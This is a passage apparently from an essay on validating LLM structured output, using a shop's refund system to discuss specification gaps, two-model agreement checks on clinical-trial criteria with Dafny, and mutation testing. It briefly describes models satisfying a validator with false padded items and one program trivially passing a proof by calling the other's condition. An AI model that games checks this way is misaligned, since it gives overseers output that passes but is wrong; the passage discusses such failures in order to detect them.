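If the shop changes only the validator, it can apply the new rules to the stored outputs instead of running the model again. Any errors it finds this way must already have been there, because the outputs are identical. To do this, the shop needs the model's original text, including rejected attempts, and not just a database of accepted refunds. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* comes with the models' raw outputs, so anyone can do the same with its data.

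### Learning the gaps

Testing the third version of the claim requires a score that the optimisation doesn't use, measured before and after optimisation. The policy-rule experiment had such a score, and it showed that the lenient verifier did damage but a missing rule did no measurable harm. So a gap in the specification doesn't always lead to more failures.

The retry result in *Padding to k* shows that this can happen on a small scale without any training. The error message states what the validator requires, and the easiest way for the model to comply is to add false items. The shop could test for this by comparing first attempts with accepted retries for the same emails. If the retries fix the format but change a correct amount into a wrong one, the error messages are leading the model to errors the validator misses.

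### Whether two readers write the same rule

When the original policy is ambiguous, it is hard to tell whether somebody wrote the requirement correctly. One way to check is to have two people or two models write the requirement separately and compare the results.

Maji (2026) tried this in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, using language models and the entry criteria for 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age or weight. One model turned the criteria into a formal condition. The other read the same text, along with the names and types of the variables but not the first model's limits, and wrote a program to decide eligibility. Maji then used software for the programming language Dafny to try to prove that the condition and the program always gave the same verdict.

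| Model writing the condition | Model writing the program | Agreement | Contradictory limits | Missing criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

(The percentages leave out trials where a step failed for technical reasons.)

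Even two copies of the same model disagreed on four trials in ten. They agreed on 79% of trials with one to three criteria, but on only 15% of trials with eight or more. Part of the disagreement comes from the design, which had one model read the text literally and the other infer what it intended, so the results can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the reading style. Still, people often divide the work in a similar way, with a lawyer who reads the terms literally and a manager who knows what they are for.

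Agreement between the two models' programs is meaningful only if the programs are independent. In an earlier design, both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and they agreed on 50 of 52 documents at the first attempt. In the later design, one program contained no rules of its own and called the other model's condition, so the proof succeeded. A separate check for such calls caught this, which lowered agreement in that pairing from 14.3% to 13.2%.

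Maji also tested whether the agreed conditions were strict enough. If a condition is altered, for example by shifting a limit, inverting a comparison or making it accept everyone, the proof should fail. For 142 of the 144 agreed conditions, it failed for every altered version. One exception came from the program that called the other model's condition, and the other was a condition that no patient could ever meet.

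This test is useful for finding rules that are too loose, but like other mutation tests, it can't detect a criterion that both models overlooked. Nobody had marked the correct criteria for these trials, so two models that agree may both be wrong.

The shop could use the method for its rule that a request must come within 30 days of delivery. Two colleagues would each write the rule from the published terms without talking to each other, then run both versions on the stored records. The versions may differ on whether the day of delivery counts, or on how to treat an order that arrives in two parcels. Each record on which the versions disagree points to a sentence in the terms that needs rewriting.

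### Inspecting and repairing a specification

If some failures do end up in the specification, a defender of validators can reply that this is a better place for them, because people can read a specification and repair it. A preference in a model's behaviour is much harder to find, and an instruction in a prompt may not work. Once the shop adds a working rule that refunds must be in the order's currency, the validator rejects every later refund in the wrong currency.

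There is decent evidence for this reply. Usman notes that a simple program could scan a schema for required fields that have a fixed list of values and no option such as "unknown". According to Usman, this scan would have caught every case in the study where the invention rate was 100%, without running a model.

Fonseca and colleagues tried two ways of testing a specification. In one, they disabled parts of a working program at random and checked whether it still passed verification. If it did, the specification didn't require those parts. They rediscovered the missing requirement about repeated requests this way, but in one function it took about 8,000 attempts on average. In the other, they worked out what the specification allowed by combining it with the specification of a simple counter. They proved that the counter could have any value after a single operation.

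The shop can do the second exercise on paper by writing the worst record that satisfies every rule. Under the original rules, that might be a full refund on a stranger's order, sent ten times. The empty decision record in *Record Sufficiency* served the same purpose, and two stricter checks in that paper rejected it.

A gap also does no damage by itself. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verification tool has a matching flaw. Similarly, the shop pays a wrong refund only if the model makes an error that the validator doesn't catch.

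The reply assumes that somebody reads the specification and notices what is missing. Fonseca and colleagues admit that they initially missed that the specification left out repeated requests, although its developers knew. After the report, the developers documented the omission in a code comment. Until the shop has the data to check promised amounts, it could add a similar note about them, so that the accountants know which refunds they still have to compare with the emails.
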